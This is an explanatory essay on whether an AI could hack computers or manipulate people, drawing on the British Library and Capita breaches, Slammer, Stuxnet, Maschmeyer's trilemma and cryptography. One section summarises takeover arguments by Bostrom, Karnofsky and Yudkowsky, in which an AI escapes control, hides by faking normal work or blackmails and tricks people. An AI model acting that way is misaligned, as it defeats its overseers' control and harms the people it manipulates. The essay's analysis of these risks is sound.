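# How hard it is for an AI to hack computers and human minds

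## How a computer intrusion works and what films leave out

Hacking a computer means getting it to do something its owner has forbidden, such as opening private files to a stranger or locking out the people who work on it. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes also talk about "hacking" a mind, which means making someone believe or do something through words, pictures or sounds alone. Several well-known arguments about the dangers of advanced AI start from the assumption that a clever enough system could do both. How hard either would be depends on details that films mostly skip, and these are easiest to see in a real break-in.

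Security specialists call a break-in an intrusion. Many intrusions begin with a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An exploit is the working code or sequence of actions that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Software makers fix the vulnerabilities they know about by releasing updates called patches. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers start using before a fix exists. But an attacker who has someone's user name and password (their credentials) may not need a software flaw.

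### An ordinary intrusion, from start to finish

At 07:35 on Saturday 28 October 2023, a member of the technology team at the British Library, the UK's national library, could not get into the network because a criminal gang called Rhysida had locked everybody out. This was a ransomware attack, in which a gang uses malicious software (malware) to encrypt the victim's files and demands money to decrypt them, usually also threatening to publish stolen copies. The library refused to pay and later published a frank account of the attack, *Learning lessons from the cyber-attack* (2024).

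An attacker starts by finding out which of the target's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run, and who has accounts on them. This takes more patience than brilliance, and the victim seldom notices, because the probes look much like the other unsolicited traffic on the internet. Nobody knows how long Rhysida spent studying the library. The gang had to find a terminal server, a machine that lets people work on the network remotely. The library had installed it in February 2020 for outside contractors and its own administrators, and used it far more once the pandemic sent staff home.

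The next step is getting in. The terminal server asked for a password but not for multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone. The library had introduced that second check for email and other cloud services in 2020, but left out its internal network because of cost and practicality, and recorded the gap as a risk. Its investigators think the gang most likely held the credentials of a privileged account, but they can't be sure because the attackers destroyed much of the evidence. The gang may have got the credentials by repeatedly guessing passwords or by phishing, which means sending a message that tricks someone into giving a password away. Phishing is one kind of social engineering, the practice of deceiving a person into giving access, information or money. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, stated more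 firmly in its *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025) that the attack escalated because an administrator account lacked the second check.

Attackers used exploits to get in in 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, according to its *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Stolen credentials accounted for 9%, behind phishing at 11% and prior compromise (someone else had already broken in) at 10%, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek, which used the same data. These figures cover only victims who called in Mandiant.

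An ordinary account gives only limited access, so the intruder next seeks more rights, which is called privilege escalation. The library's records don't show this step, but a second British case does. On 22 March 2023 an employee of Capita, an outsourcing company, downloaded a malicious file by mistake. Less than five hours later the attacker had logged on with a domain administrator account, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *ICO fines Capita for UK GDPR infringements* (2025). A domain is the central directory that decides who may use which machine in a company network, and its administrators can access nearly everything on that network. The usual defence is tiering, which keeps the most powerful accounts off everyday computers, where an intruder could capture them. Capita had no tiering, and it had not fixed this weakness even though people had flagged it on at least three occasions,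 according to the regulator's statement *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025).

With better rights, the intruder can begin lateral movement, going from the first compromised machine to others on the same network. The first trace of an outsider at the British Library dates from 23:29 on Wednesday 25 October, and the first lateral movement came only three minutes later. Learning the network takes longer, because the intruder has to find out where the backups are, which server holds the payroll and which accounts give access to which systems. The library's network had grown out of the merger of many older collections, and its tangled structure gave the gang wider access than a modern design would have. Malware called a worm spreads without human help by copying itself from machine to machine. A botnet is a large set of compromised machines under one operator's control.

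The intruder has to stay unnoticed throughout, but both of these attacks triggered alerts. The library's monitoring system blocked the suspicious activity at 00:21, less than an hour after the first trace, and alerted the IT security manager at 01:15. The manager extended the block, ran a scan that found nothing and watched the logs. In the morning the infrastructure team also checked, saw nothing obviously malicious, reset the password and unblocked the account. The library now believes the activity it had blocked was the gang's reconnaissance. At Capita, a high-priority alert went off within ten minutes of the download. The company aimed to respond within an hour, but its security centre was short of staff and took 58 hours to isolate the infected device. By then the attacker had held domain administrator rights for more than two days, and isolating that device didn't end the intrusion.

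Mandiant measures this stage as dwell time, the period between the break-in and its discovery. The median in its 2025 cases was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage cases, and also 122 days for cases involving North Koreans hired as remote IT workers. Dwell time partly reflects what the intruder wants, since a spy benefits from staying while a ransomware gang must eventually announce itself, so 14 days is a poor guide to how much time an intruder needs.

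The last stage is theft or damage. At 01:30 on the Saturday, 440GB of data left the British Library. Jisc, which provides the library's internet connection, could see the spike in its own records when the library asked afterwards. The gang copied about 600GB in all, just under half a million documents. It took whole sections of the finance, technology and personnel drives, then searched everywhere else for file names containing words like "passport" or "confidential". It also used the library's own administrative tools to copy 22 databases. Then it encrypted or destroyed servers. This did the most lasting harm, because the library had safe copies of its digital collections but nothing to restore them onto. The library was still rebuilding the following March.

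Newer defensive software stopped the gang from encrypting the library's laptops and desktops, but older software on the servers failed. The cloud systems for finance and payroll kept working normally. Encryption on the electoral roll database seems to have kept the gang out of it, and the library stored no credit card numbers. The attack took about 56 hours from the first trace to the lockout. Over nine days at Capita, an attacker stole nearly a terabyte of data on 6.6 million people, then deployed ransomware on 31 March and reset every user's password.

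### The sixty-second version

In *Swordfish* (2001), a criminal gives a hacker a laptop and one minute to break into a US Department of Defense system while a henchman holds a gun to the hacker's head. The hacker types very fast and gets in.

The scene keeps only the moment of entry from the sequence above. The hacker has not studied the system and has no stolen password or prepared exploit, and nobody at the Department of Defense is on shift. The film never shows whose account he has entered or what it allows him to do. It treats getting in as winning, whereas Rhysida still needed about 50 hours between its first trace on the network and the large transfer of data. Most importantly, he needs no luck, while the real intruders depended on an institution putting off a second check, an understaffed team answering a warning late, and careful people unblocking an account in good faith.

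The scene gets a few things right. Single steps can be very quick, as the library's three minutes show, and a person with the correct password needs only seconds to log in. Criminal groups also hire specialists to break in, as Travolta's character does. SecurityWeek reports that the median time between a first break-in and the hand-over to a second criminal group fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That interval starts after the break-in has succeeded, so it doesn't measure how long breaking in takes, as the film's stopwatch does. Mandiant's researchers think the hand-over is often automatic, with the first group installing the second group's malware directly.

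*WarGames* (1983) is more realistic, despite its talking military computer. Its teenage hero finds his school's password on a sheet of paper in the school office, and he gets into the military system only after long research into the life of the man who programmed it.

### The claim about AI

The serious version of the assumption comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He names six "superpowers", the abilities that would matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary used by an online reading group, lists them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The AI would use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure and to escape human control. Social manipulation would also help it escape, win support and steer people towards what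 it wanted. Its aim would be what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a big enough lead, technological or otherwise, for complete world domination.

Bostrom defines a superpower as an ability that substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so it is nearly a truism that a machine with the hacking superpower could break into most systems. The dispute is over whether more intelligence always brings more access. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the reading-group summary quotes, thinks Bostrom assumes this without showing it. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asks what follows if the better comparison is an elephant and a mouse. The British Library case partly supports both men. Rhysida got in with ordinary skill, so a more intelligent attacker could presumably have got in too, and into better-defended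 places. But greater intelligence would not have let an attacker copy out 440GB faster than the library's connection could carry it.

Other writers reach a similar worry from weaker assumptions. In *Some conceptual highlights from Disjunctive Scenarios*, Kaj Sotala argues that an AI need not be superhuman at everything, since skill in cyberwarfare or social manipulation alone might be enough to cause a catastrophe, which he defines as ten million deaths or more. He adds that the level of skill needed depends on how good the defences are at the time. Holden Karnofsky doesn't assume superhuman ability at all. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That number depends on a forecast of future costs and could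 be far off. The argument would still hold with a smaller number, because many competent attackers working at once could try a great many networks, even if none of them could break into a particular network any faster.

Unplugging the servers may not stop an AI. Karnofsky expects AIs to find somewhere safe to run, through human allies or by faking normal work on a company's own machines. An open-weight model can't be shut down from one place, because anyone can download its parameters and run it.

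These writers all have to explain how a machine with no body gets anything done. Engineers call the parts of a robot that act on the world, such as arms, wheels and grippers, its effectors. An AI without physical effectors can only send signals. It can send a machine data, such as a password, a command or an exploit, and it can send a person words, pictures and sounds. A signal has no physical effect until a machine accepts it or a person acts on it. An AI agent, meaning an AI model that uses tools and acts over many steps towards a goal, can send more signals than a chatbot and react to the responses, but it still depends on machines accepting its signals or people acting on them.

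Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this is hardly a limit. On the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they point out that an AI could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or simply ask. When OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT, so many users demanded it back that it surprised the company's own researchers. Another AI model brought hundreds of people out for a Halloween parade that did not exist. In both cases, people did something easy that they already wanted to do. Talking an administrator out of a password is harder, and talking a guard into freeing a confined AI is harder still. Yudkowsky has tried the latter himself in role-played games.

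Computers and human minds may also differ in kind as targets. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, argued in *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021) that an AI finds loopholes most easily where the rules are formal, the goal is explicit and it gets feedback on how it is doing. He expected the vagueness of most real systems to protect them in the near term. A computer network has little of that protection, because an attacker knows at once whether a log-in worked. Feedback in a conversation is much less clear, and a sentence that persuades one person may annoy another. Schneier also expected AI to help defenders in the long run, because they can use it to find and patch flaws before release, but only after a dangerous period while old systems remain in use.

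### Possible, how long, how reliably

People often treat three separate questions about hacking as one: whether an attack was possible, how long it took, and how reliably it worked. Films usually present hacking as possible, finished within a minute, and certain to work.

One success shows that an attack is possible, but only under the conditions in which it happened. Researchers often test attacks in a cyber range, a simulated computer network. If nobody is defending that network, the test omits the stage at which Capita and the British Library each had a chance to stop the intruder.

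The time an intrusion takes is easy to undercount. The library's 56 hours start at the first trace investigators could find, so they leave out any time Rhysida spent beforehand picking a victim and getting a password. For an attack that uses an exploit, the full time includes the weeks or months someone spent finding the flaw.

Reliability is the hardest to learn about, because failed break-ins rarely produce an official report. Neither British case shows how many other organisations the same criminals tried and failed to break into that month. A gang can make good money with a method that works against one network in a hundred, because it doesn't matter which one. The same method is nearly useless to an attacker who must get into one particular network on a particular night, as some of the AI scenarios require. When researchers study persuasion, they can at least count the failures. They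 measure a persuasion effect, which is the average change in belief or behaviour compared with people who did not receive the message, and that average includes the people the message didn't affect.

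## Two worms: the speed of Slammer and the precision of Stuxnet

The nearest real event to the instant hacking in films is the Slammer worm, which spread around the world in about ten minutes on 25 January 2003. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, wrecked machinery from a distance, as film hackers also do. That took its makers years, and they probably needed a working copy of part of the target to practise on.

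### One small packet

Slammer infected computers running Microsoft's database program SQL Server or its desktop version. The program had a buffer overflow, a vulnerability in which incoming data runs past the space set aside for it and overwrites other memory, letting an attacker run code on the computer. The security researcher David Litchfield found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch before anyone announced the flaw publicly. Slammer therefore did not exploit a zero-day, and owners of the infected machines had had about six months to install the patch.

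*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed the outbreak from traffic arriving at monitored blocks of internet addresses. The best record came from an otherwise unused network at the University of Wisconsin, which had no ordinary traffic to obscure the worm's.

Slammer was 376 bytes long. With addressing information, it fitted into a single 404-byte packet (the unit in which the internet carries data), about as many characters as a short paragraph of English. Code Red, a worm from July 2001, was ten times that size. More importantly, Code Red had to open a connection to each machine before attacking it, by sending a request and waiting for a reply or a time-out. It tried about a hundred machines at once and still spent most of its time waiting.

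Slammer could take over a machine running SQL Server with one packet, without first opening a connection. An infected computer could therefore send copies to random addresses as fast as its line would carry them, without checking whether any had arrived. Moore and his team saw a single machine send 26,000 copies a second. Early in the outbreak, the average was about 4,000 per infected machine.

### How fast a worm grows

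The year before Slammer, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, had fitted a simple equation to Code Red. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines, I the number infected so far, and b the number of new victims that one infected machine finds in a given time at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still untouched. The infection then grows at the rate

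dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

Epidemics in a closed population follow the same curve. At first I/N is close to zero, the bracket is close to 1, and growth is exponential. Later, more of the random probes land on infected machines, so the bracket shrinks and growth slows as I approaches N. Staniford and colleagues assumed that nobody patches during the outbreak and that every infected machine spreads the worm equally fast. Neither assumption is quite true, but the curve fitted Code Red well, with b at about 1.8 victims an hour.

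Slammer's scanning rate gives a rough value of b. The internet had about 4.3 billion addresses at the time, and some 75,000 of them, or one in 57,000, led to a vulnerable machine. At 4,000 probes a second, a copy of the worm would hit a vulnerable machine about every 14 seconds. Each victim also starts probing immediately, so the infected population doubles faster, about every 10 seconds (the doubling time is 0.69/b). Moore and colleagues give a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one, for the first minute, whereas Code Red took 37 minutes to double.

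The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. The same report puts the early rate at about 7 victims a minute for each infected machine and calls this equivalent to the 8.5-second doubling time. Seven a minute is one victim every 8.6 seconds, but by the equation that rate would double the number of infected machines in about 6 seconds. The discrepancy doesn't change the general picture, since either doubling time is far too short for anyone to react.

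Going from one machine to 75,000 takes just over 16 doublings, because 2 to the power 16 is 65,536. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, that is about 140 seconds. The equation predicts a slightly slower spread because its bracket accounts for the falling number of fresh victims. It puts the worm on half the machines after 140 seconds and on 90% after about 165 seconds. The real worm took up to ten minutes to reach 90%, so something other than a shortage of fresh victims must have slowed it.

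Slammer was limited mostly by its own traffic. If 75,000 machines had each kept sending 4,000 copies a second, they would have sent 300 million a second in total, but the actual peak, after about three minutes, was 55 million. Copies of the worm on the same network competed for the same outgoing line, and some networks shut down under the load.

*Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) also found two mistakes in the code that generated the worm's random addresses. Because of them, each copy cycled through only part of the internet, but the copies started from different points, so together they could still reach almost every address. The mistakes may help to explain why the worm covered the internet more slowly than simple arithmetic predicts. At 55 million properly random probes a second, it would have reached 90% of all addresses in about three minutes, but the team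 estimates that it took a little more than ten.

The monitors recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, which is a minimum because they could not detect every copy of the worm. The team could not tell exactly when each machine was infected, so the "90% within ten minutes" figure looks more like an inference from the scanning rate than a count.

### What Slammer could and couldn't do

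Slammer spread too fast for anyone to stop it by hand. Within an hour many sites were blocking its packets, which was unusually easy because the worm used a network port that little else depended on. But it had infected nearly every vulnerable machine before the first blocks went up.

Clogged network lines and disabled database servers led airlines to cancel flights and knocked out part of Bank of America's cash-machine network and the data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. The worm had no payload, meaning no code to do anything beyond spreading, but it could easily have had one. Nicholas Weaver, one of the investigators, said in a San Diego Supercomputer Center announcement that a slightly larger version could have erased the infected machines' hard drives. *Slammer Worm Dissection* raises the possibility of a worm that stops scanning after ten minutes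 and lies dormant. Just identifying the attack would then have taken hours or days, and investigators might never have found many of the compromised machines.

Slammer's author had no control over where the worm went or what happened next. Its 376 bytes contained an exploit and a scanner, but no code for receiving commands or sending back files. It would have been useless for breaking into a particular bank unless that bank happened to run an unpatched, reachable copy of SQL Server. A 2026 warning that AI agents could build a botnet big enough to take over the internet depends on the agents combining this kind of reach with lasting control of the machines they infect.

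Slammer didn't take exceptional skill to write either. Much of its code came from a public exploit, and *Slammer Worm Dissection* rates its author's coding skill as "decent, but not remarkable". Its ten-minute spread followed six months in which other people found the flaw, announced it and published a way to exploit it.

Staniford and colleagues had already worked out how a worm could spread faster. A worm spreads slowest at the start, when there are few copies, so they proposed a "Warhol worm" (after Andy Warhol's fifteen minutes of fame) that starts with a prepared list of likely victims and avoids probing the same address twice. In their simulation, it infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in roughly 15 minutes. They also described a "flash worm" that starts with a list of almost every possible target, and estimated that it would need less than 30 seconds.

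Slammer beat the fifteen-minute prediction without using either trick, and Bradner (2003), in the Network World column *Doing better than Andy*, concluded that even these researchers had been too conservative. In a 2004 follow-up, quoted in Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms*, they agreed that they had "grossly over-estimated" the time when they predicted 30 seconds. They simulated a flash version of Slammer, which reached 95% of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds.

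Half a second is as fast as hacking in films, but the figure comes from a simulation and leaves out most of the preparation. The attacker must already have an exploit that works on a million machines and a list of their addresses. By the 2002 estimates, compiling such a list would take about two hours over a very fast connection, or several months for an attacker trying to avoid notice.

Patching some machines also slows a worm's spread to the rest. With half as many vulnerable machines, each random probe is half as likely to find one, so b halves. When Code Red became active again on 1 August 2001, its growth rate had fallen from 1.8 to about 0.7 victims an hour, from which Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems in eleven days. Patching fails against a zero-day, and it does little against a flash worm, which does not probe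 at random.

### What Stuxnet's makers had to know

Unlike Slammer, which treated every computer alike, Stuxnet was made to attack one building, the enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, and most of its makers' work had little to do with breaking into computers. The fullest account is *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), which combines an analysis of the code with information about the plant, some of it from photographs and film of the control room.

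A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier and lighter atoms begin to separate. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many into a cascade, in which each stage feeds the next. Iran's Natanz plant used cascades of 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. The centrifuge was an obsolete European design that the Pakistani trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. Iran never got it to run reliably, so it made centrifuges faster than they broke.

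Iran built a protection system to keep a cascade running when individual centrifuges failed. Valves could cut off a vibrating centrifuge from the pipes so that engineers could replace it. Shutting off too many centrifuges in the same stage raised the gas pressure there and endangered the rest, so each stage had another valve to release the excess gas.

The first known version of Stuxnet used this system to attack the plant. (Somebody submitted it to VirusTotal, a shared malware-checking service, in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was.) The worm sat inside the industrial controllers, the small computers that operate the valves. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the plant looked normal to its operators. Meanwhile, it closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not get out. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty,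 that it kept the relief valves shut by miscalibrating the pressure sensors.

Whoever wrote Stuxnet had to know which controllers and sensors Iran had bought, how it had numbered and connected them, and what workarounds it had improvised for its unreliable machines. Even a slight change to the layout could have made the attack do nothing or crash in a way that revealed it, and Iran did change the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades over time.

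In 2009 Stuxnet's makers switched to a simpler attack on the rotors' speed. The centrifuges normally turned at 63,000 revolutions a minute. Stuxnet ran them at 84,600 for a quarter of an hour, then about a month later took fifty minutes to slow them almost to a standstill and bring them back up. A rotor vibrates at certain speeds along the way, and it may break each time it passes through one. Langner found replayed sensor readings only in the earlier attack, though popular accounts usually attribute them to this one. In the 2009 attack the worm suspended the normal control program, so any display would have kept showing the last values it received. Langner thinks anyone in the hall who had taken off their ear protectors would have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down together.

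We can only infer how the makers tested all this. Langner argues that code this complicated could not have worked without testing, and that tests on empty centrifuges would have been useless because extra pressure and speed have completely different effects when there is no gas inside. He concludes that the testers must have had a working cascade of the same model, running on real uranium hexafluoride. No criminal gang could secretly build such a replica of a secret plant.

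### Getting in, and getting found

A worm can reach a computer that has no internet connection if someone carries an infected device to it. Technicians programmed the controllers at Natanz from ordinary Windows computers, often laptops. Someone had to install the early version of Stuxnet on such a computer, or open an infected settings file from a USB stick. The 2009 version could copy itself between computers on a shared network and through USB sticks. Langner takes this as a sign that the makers had lost their direct route to the people with access.

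In both cases the attackers got around the plant's defences by going through its contractors. These firms were less careful about security than the plant, and their staff were allowed to bring in laptops and connect them. The contractors didn't need to know they were carrying the worm. This method is slower than any network connection, because the worm can reach the plant only when a contractor goes to work there.

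The later version of Stuxnet used several zero-days in Windows, along with stolen digital certificates that made it look like legitimate software. These helped it spread but also made it conspicuous. The earlier version had looked like an ordinary, perhaps pirated, Siemens project, but anyone who studied the new one could see that a serious organisation had written it. A small Belarusian antivirus company, VirusBlokAda, found it in June 2010. On the controllers, Stuxnet used no zero-days, only features that the manufacturer had put there on purpose, which are harder to patch.

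By then Stuxnet was on roughly 100,000 computers around the world. Langner thinks contractors carried it from Natanz to their other clients, whose networks stretched across continents. He rejects the usual account, that a programming error let it escape onto the internet, because the copies inside the controllers could not infect a computer. He also thinks the makers expected it to spread this way, since the worm sent them a record of where it had been. But they had no way to remove it from infected controllers, and after Iran's telecoms provider cut the connection to their servers in August 2010, Stuxnet ran entirely by itself.

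Stuxnet's effect is uncertain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more breakage than they expected even from this centrifuge model. They say only that Stuxnet could have been the cause. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that a limited number of centrifuges were damaged. Langner warns that the problems in inspectors' 2009 reports might have had nothing to do with Stuxnet, and nobody knows how many controllers it infected. He still estimates that it set the programme back by two years.

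He also thinks the makers could have destroyed far more and decided not to. Breaking hundreds of centrifuges at once would have led Iran's engineers to the cause. It would also have gained little, because Iran was running about 4,000 in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in store. A slow run of unexplained failures did about as much harm to the programme and made the engineers doubt their own competence.

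Langner calls digital weapons "dirt cheap" next to conventional ones, but says that Stuxnet needed the resources of a state, above all for testing. Once the engineers at Natanz knew what to look for, they could find the worm on a computer by searching for one file name, though cleaning the controllers was more work. Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) and Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) both use the case to question grander claims about cyberwar. Their work helped persuade Lennart Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zürich, that such operations usually achieve less than people expect, and he has proposed a general reason why.

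### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, compares hacking to the work of undercover agents. A spy who takes a job in a factory and quietly damages its machines is using the enemy's own equipment, and stays useful only while nobody notices. Hackers do the same with computers. They have to find a weakness in a system that someone else designed, use it without setting off an alarm, gain control of the system, and keep that control until they get the effect they want. He argues that the need for secrecy limits the operation in three ways:

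- Speed is the time from starting an operation to its first effects. It suffers because studying an unfamiliar system and writing exploits for it can take months.
- Intensity covers both how badly each target suffers and how many targets there are. It suffers because every extra machine is another chance of discovery.
- Control means control over the system and over what happens through it. Attackers control only the parts they understand, and they lose those when the victim finds them.

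Maschmeyer's trilemma is that improving speed, damage or control tends to worsen the other two, if everything else stays the same. An attacker who hurries has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. One who wants to do more damage needs more access, which raises the risk of being noticed. Maschmeyer holds that nobody can maximise more than two of the three at once. His example of lost control is the Morris worm of 1988, which its author meant as a harmless way to map the network but which disrupted much of the early internet.

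Maschmeyer tests the theory on five disruptive Russian operations against Ukraine, which attempted election interference, sabotage and economic disruption. He chose this conflict because hackers should do well when a leading cyber power attacks a much weaker neighbour over several years. The best-known attacks hit the electricity grid. In December 2015, intruders who had spent months inside the networks of three regional electricity companies cut off about 225,000 customers, but the companies restored supply within hours. An attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Maschmeyer finds that the five operations together brought Russia little strategic benefit. The grid attacks, at least, fit the pattern of long preparation for a brief effect, but five operations in one war are a small sample.

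Slammer fits the trilemma, since it was very fast, reached a huge number of machines and was under nobody's control. It also shows that the trade-off is looser than it sounds. Weaver's slightly larger version would have done far more damage and spread almost as fast. Slammer's author also didn't need the months of study that Maschmeyer expects, having copied a published exploit and had no particular victim in mind. The trilemma constrains attackers much less when they don't care whom they hit.

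Stuxnet was slow and, inside Natanz, very precise. When its makers gave it more ways to spread, they lost the secrecy that had protected it, as Maschmeyer would predict. He describes the spread beyond Natanz as apparently accidental, but Langner thinks the makers foresaw and accepted it. If Langner is right, we need to distinguish control over where the worm went from control over what it did there. The makers lost the first but kept some of the second, because the attack code acted only on controllers whose configuration matched their target's, so the infection of 100,000 computers elsewhere was embarrassing but not catastrophic.

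The theory is also hard to prove wrong. It describes tendencies with everything else held equal, and two real attacks are never equal in skill, money or luck. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objects that the verdict of "limited utility" leaves out several key factors. One such factor may be what attackers learn. Langner thinks Stuxnet mattered less to Iran's enrichment than to American military planning, because it showed that such weapons work. Maschmeyer (2022) replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that any operation relying on secret exploitation is subject to the trilemma, and that such operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent. A Lawfare review of his later book agrees with him, and credits him with the insight that hacking is often less effective than older methods of subversion.

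Maschmeyer's argument covers manipulation, disruption and damage, but not spying, where the attacker only wants to read. A thief who has copied half a million documents from a library still has them after somebody notices.

### Where AI would help

If an AI were very good at hacking, everything else would no longer stay equal. Much of the delay in Maschmeyer's account comes from people learning how a system works and writing code to exploit it. If a machine did that in a day, an attacker could be faster without being more careless, or could use the time saved to cover his tracks. The three aims might still conflict, but the attacker could achieve more of each.

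How much an AI's programming skill helps an attacker depends on the target. For a worm like Slammer, the exploit was nearly the whole job, so an AI that could find such flaws by itself would remove the six months that owners had to patch. Stuxnet also required intelligence, infiltration and testing, which according to Langner were the parts that needed a state. Faster programming does not supply a centrifuge cascade full of uranium gas for testing, or make a contractor bring an infected laptop into the plant any sooner. UK researchers have tried AI agents on a simulated industrial plant, which gives some indication of their skill with controllers but does not test those other tasks.

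Langner worried more about attacks on ordinary power stations and chemical plants than about another attack like the one on Natanz. These plants use standard equipment from a handful of suppliers, so an attacker can study one and use what they learn against many. He thought an attacker willing to accept less reliability in exchange for more targets would not need a state's resources. He wrote this in 2013, when people still had to do all the programming themselves.

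## Encryption and proven software: what mathematics rules out

Slammer got in through a programming mistake, and a cleverer attacker can always hope to find another. Encryption and formally verified software are supposed to contain no such mistakes, so if any systems are impossible to break into with intelligence alone, these are the most likely candidates. Encryption turns data into a form nobody can read without a secret number, the key. Formally verified software comes with a mathematical proof that the program does what its specification requires.

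### Guessing the key

AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's web traffic and stored files, often uses a key of 128 bits. Each bit is 0 or 1, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Someone who tries them one by one will on average find the right key halfway through, after 1.7 × 10^38 guesses. Suppose they own a machine that tests a billion billion (10^18) keys a second:

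1.7 × 10^38 ÷ 10^18 = 1.7 × 10^20 seconds

A year has about 32 million seconds, so the search takes roughly five trillion years, nearly 400 times the age of the universe. A million such machines would still need five million years, and each extra bit in the key doubles that time.

Being clever doesn't help with this kind of search, because a random key has no pattern to notice. It also gives no partial credit. At the end of *WarGames* the military computer finds a ten-character launch code one character at a time, which would take at most 360 guesses if each character is a letter or a digit. A lock that reveals nothing until all ten are right allows 3.7 million billion combinations. (Passwords that people choose are another matter, since people are predictable and an attacker can start with the likely ones.)

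### Proven and conjectured security

The estimate of five trillion years assumes that the attacker can only guess keys. A cipher is a fixed procedure, and a mathematician may find a shortcut through it. A shortcut that reduced the work by a factor of 2^48 would shorten the search on the same imaginary machine to about a week. The best published attack on full 128-bit AES reduces the work by a factor of about four, which leaves more than a trillion years.

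Nobody has proved that a better shortcut doesn't exist for AES or any other cipher in common use. A general proof that public-key ciphers have no such shortcut would settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science about whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. Cryptographers assume a cipher is secure mostly because many able people have tried to break it and failed. At a 2024 conference panel, described in TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*, the cryptographer Tal Rabin said that such assumptions are in some ways a social belief system. That April, the researcher Yilei Chen had claimed a fast attack on a family of new ciphers, and experts took eight days to find his error.

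The one-time pad is a provably secure way to encrypt messages. The sender and receiver share a random key that is as long as the message and use it only once. The sender combines the key with the message letter by letter. If a spy intercepts six letters, one possible key turns them into ATTACK, another turns them into DEFEND, and every other six-letter text has its own key. All these keys are equally likely, so the spy learns only the length of the message. Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949, and it holds even against an attacker with unlimited intelligence and computing power.

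The proof that a one-time pad is unbreakable assumes the pad is used correctly, which includes never reusing any of the key. In the 1940s a Soviet manufacturer printed some pages of key twice, and American and British codebreakers eventually read at least parts of about 3,000 messages. The pad is also impractical for most purposes, because the key has to be as long as the message and somebody has to deliver it safely beforehand.

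Web browsers rely instead on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never met agree on a secret key over a line anyone can tap. It also provides digital signatures, which show that a website or software update is genuine. Each private key has a matching public key that everyone can see. In principle, anyone could work out the private key from the public one, so security depends on that calculation being too hard. For RSA, the oldest widely used system, the calculation means splitting a huge number into its two prime factors. For elliptic-curve cryptography, it means solving a problem about points on a curve. On a 256-bit curve, the best published attack for ordinary computers takes about 2^128 steps, similar to guessing a 128-bit AES key.

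Faster computers and better mathematics have already made longer RSA keys necessary. Early secure web connections used 512-bit RSA keys, and the minimum rose to 1,024 bits in 2012 and 2,048 bits in 2014, according to Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*.

Quantum computers exploit quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers. Since 1994 mathematicians have known a quantum method that would break both RSA and elliptic curves, but nobody has yet built a machine big enough to run it on real keys. AES would be weakened much less, and doubling the key length would restore its safety margin. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, warned in *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023) that spies could collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later. In 2024 the US standards institute, NIST, issued replacements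 that should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. They include ML-KEM, for agreeing keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rest on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions, and their security is also a conjecture.

### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the operators of America's most sensitive government systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its new reason was that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that weakened some of the cryptography in use. Many people confused these discoveries with four papers on lattices that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had published two days earlier.

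An unreleased Claude model discovered the results reported in Anthropic's papers. The main result is a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems underlying ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The work it requires grows more slowly with key size than that of earlier attacks, so it would be faster for large enough keys, but those keys would be far bigger than any in use. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that at real key sizes the algorithm is "dramatically slower than the methods that already exist".

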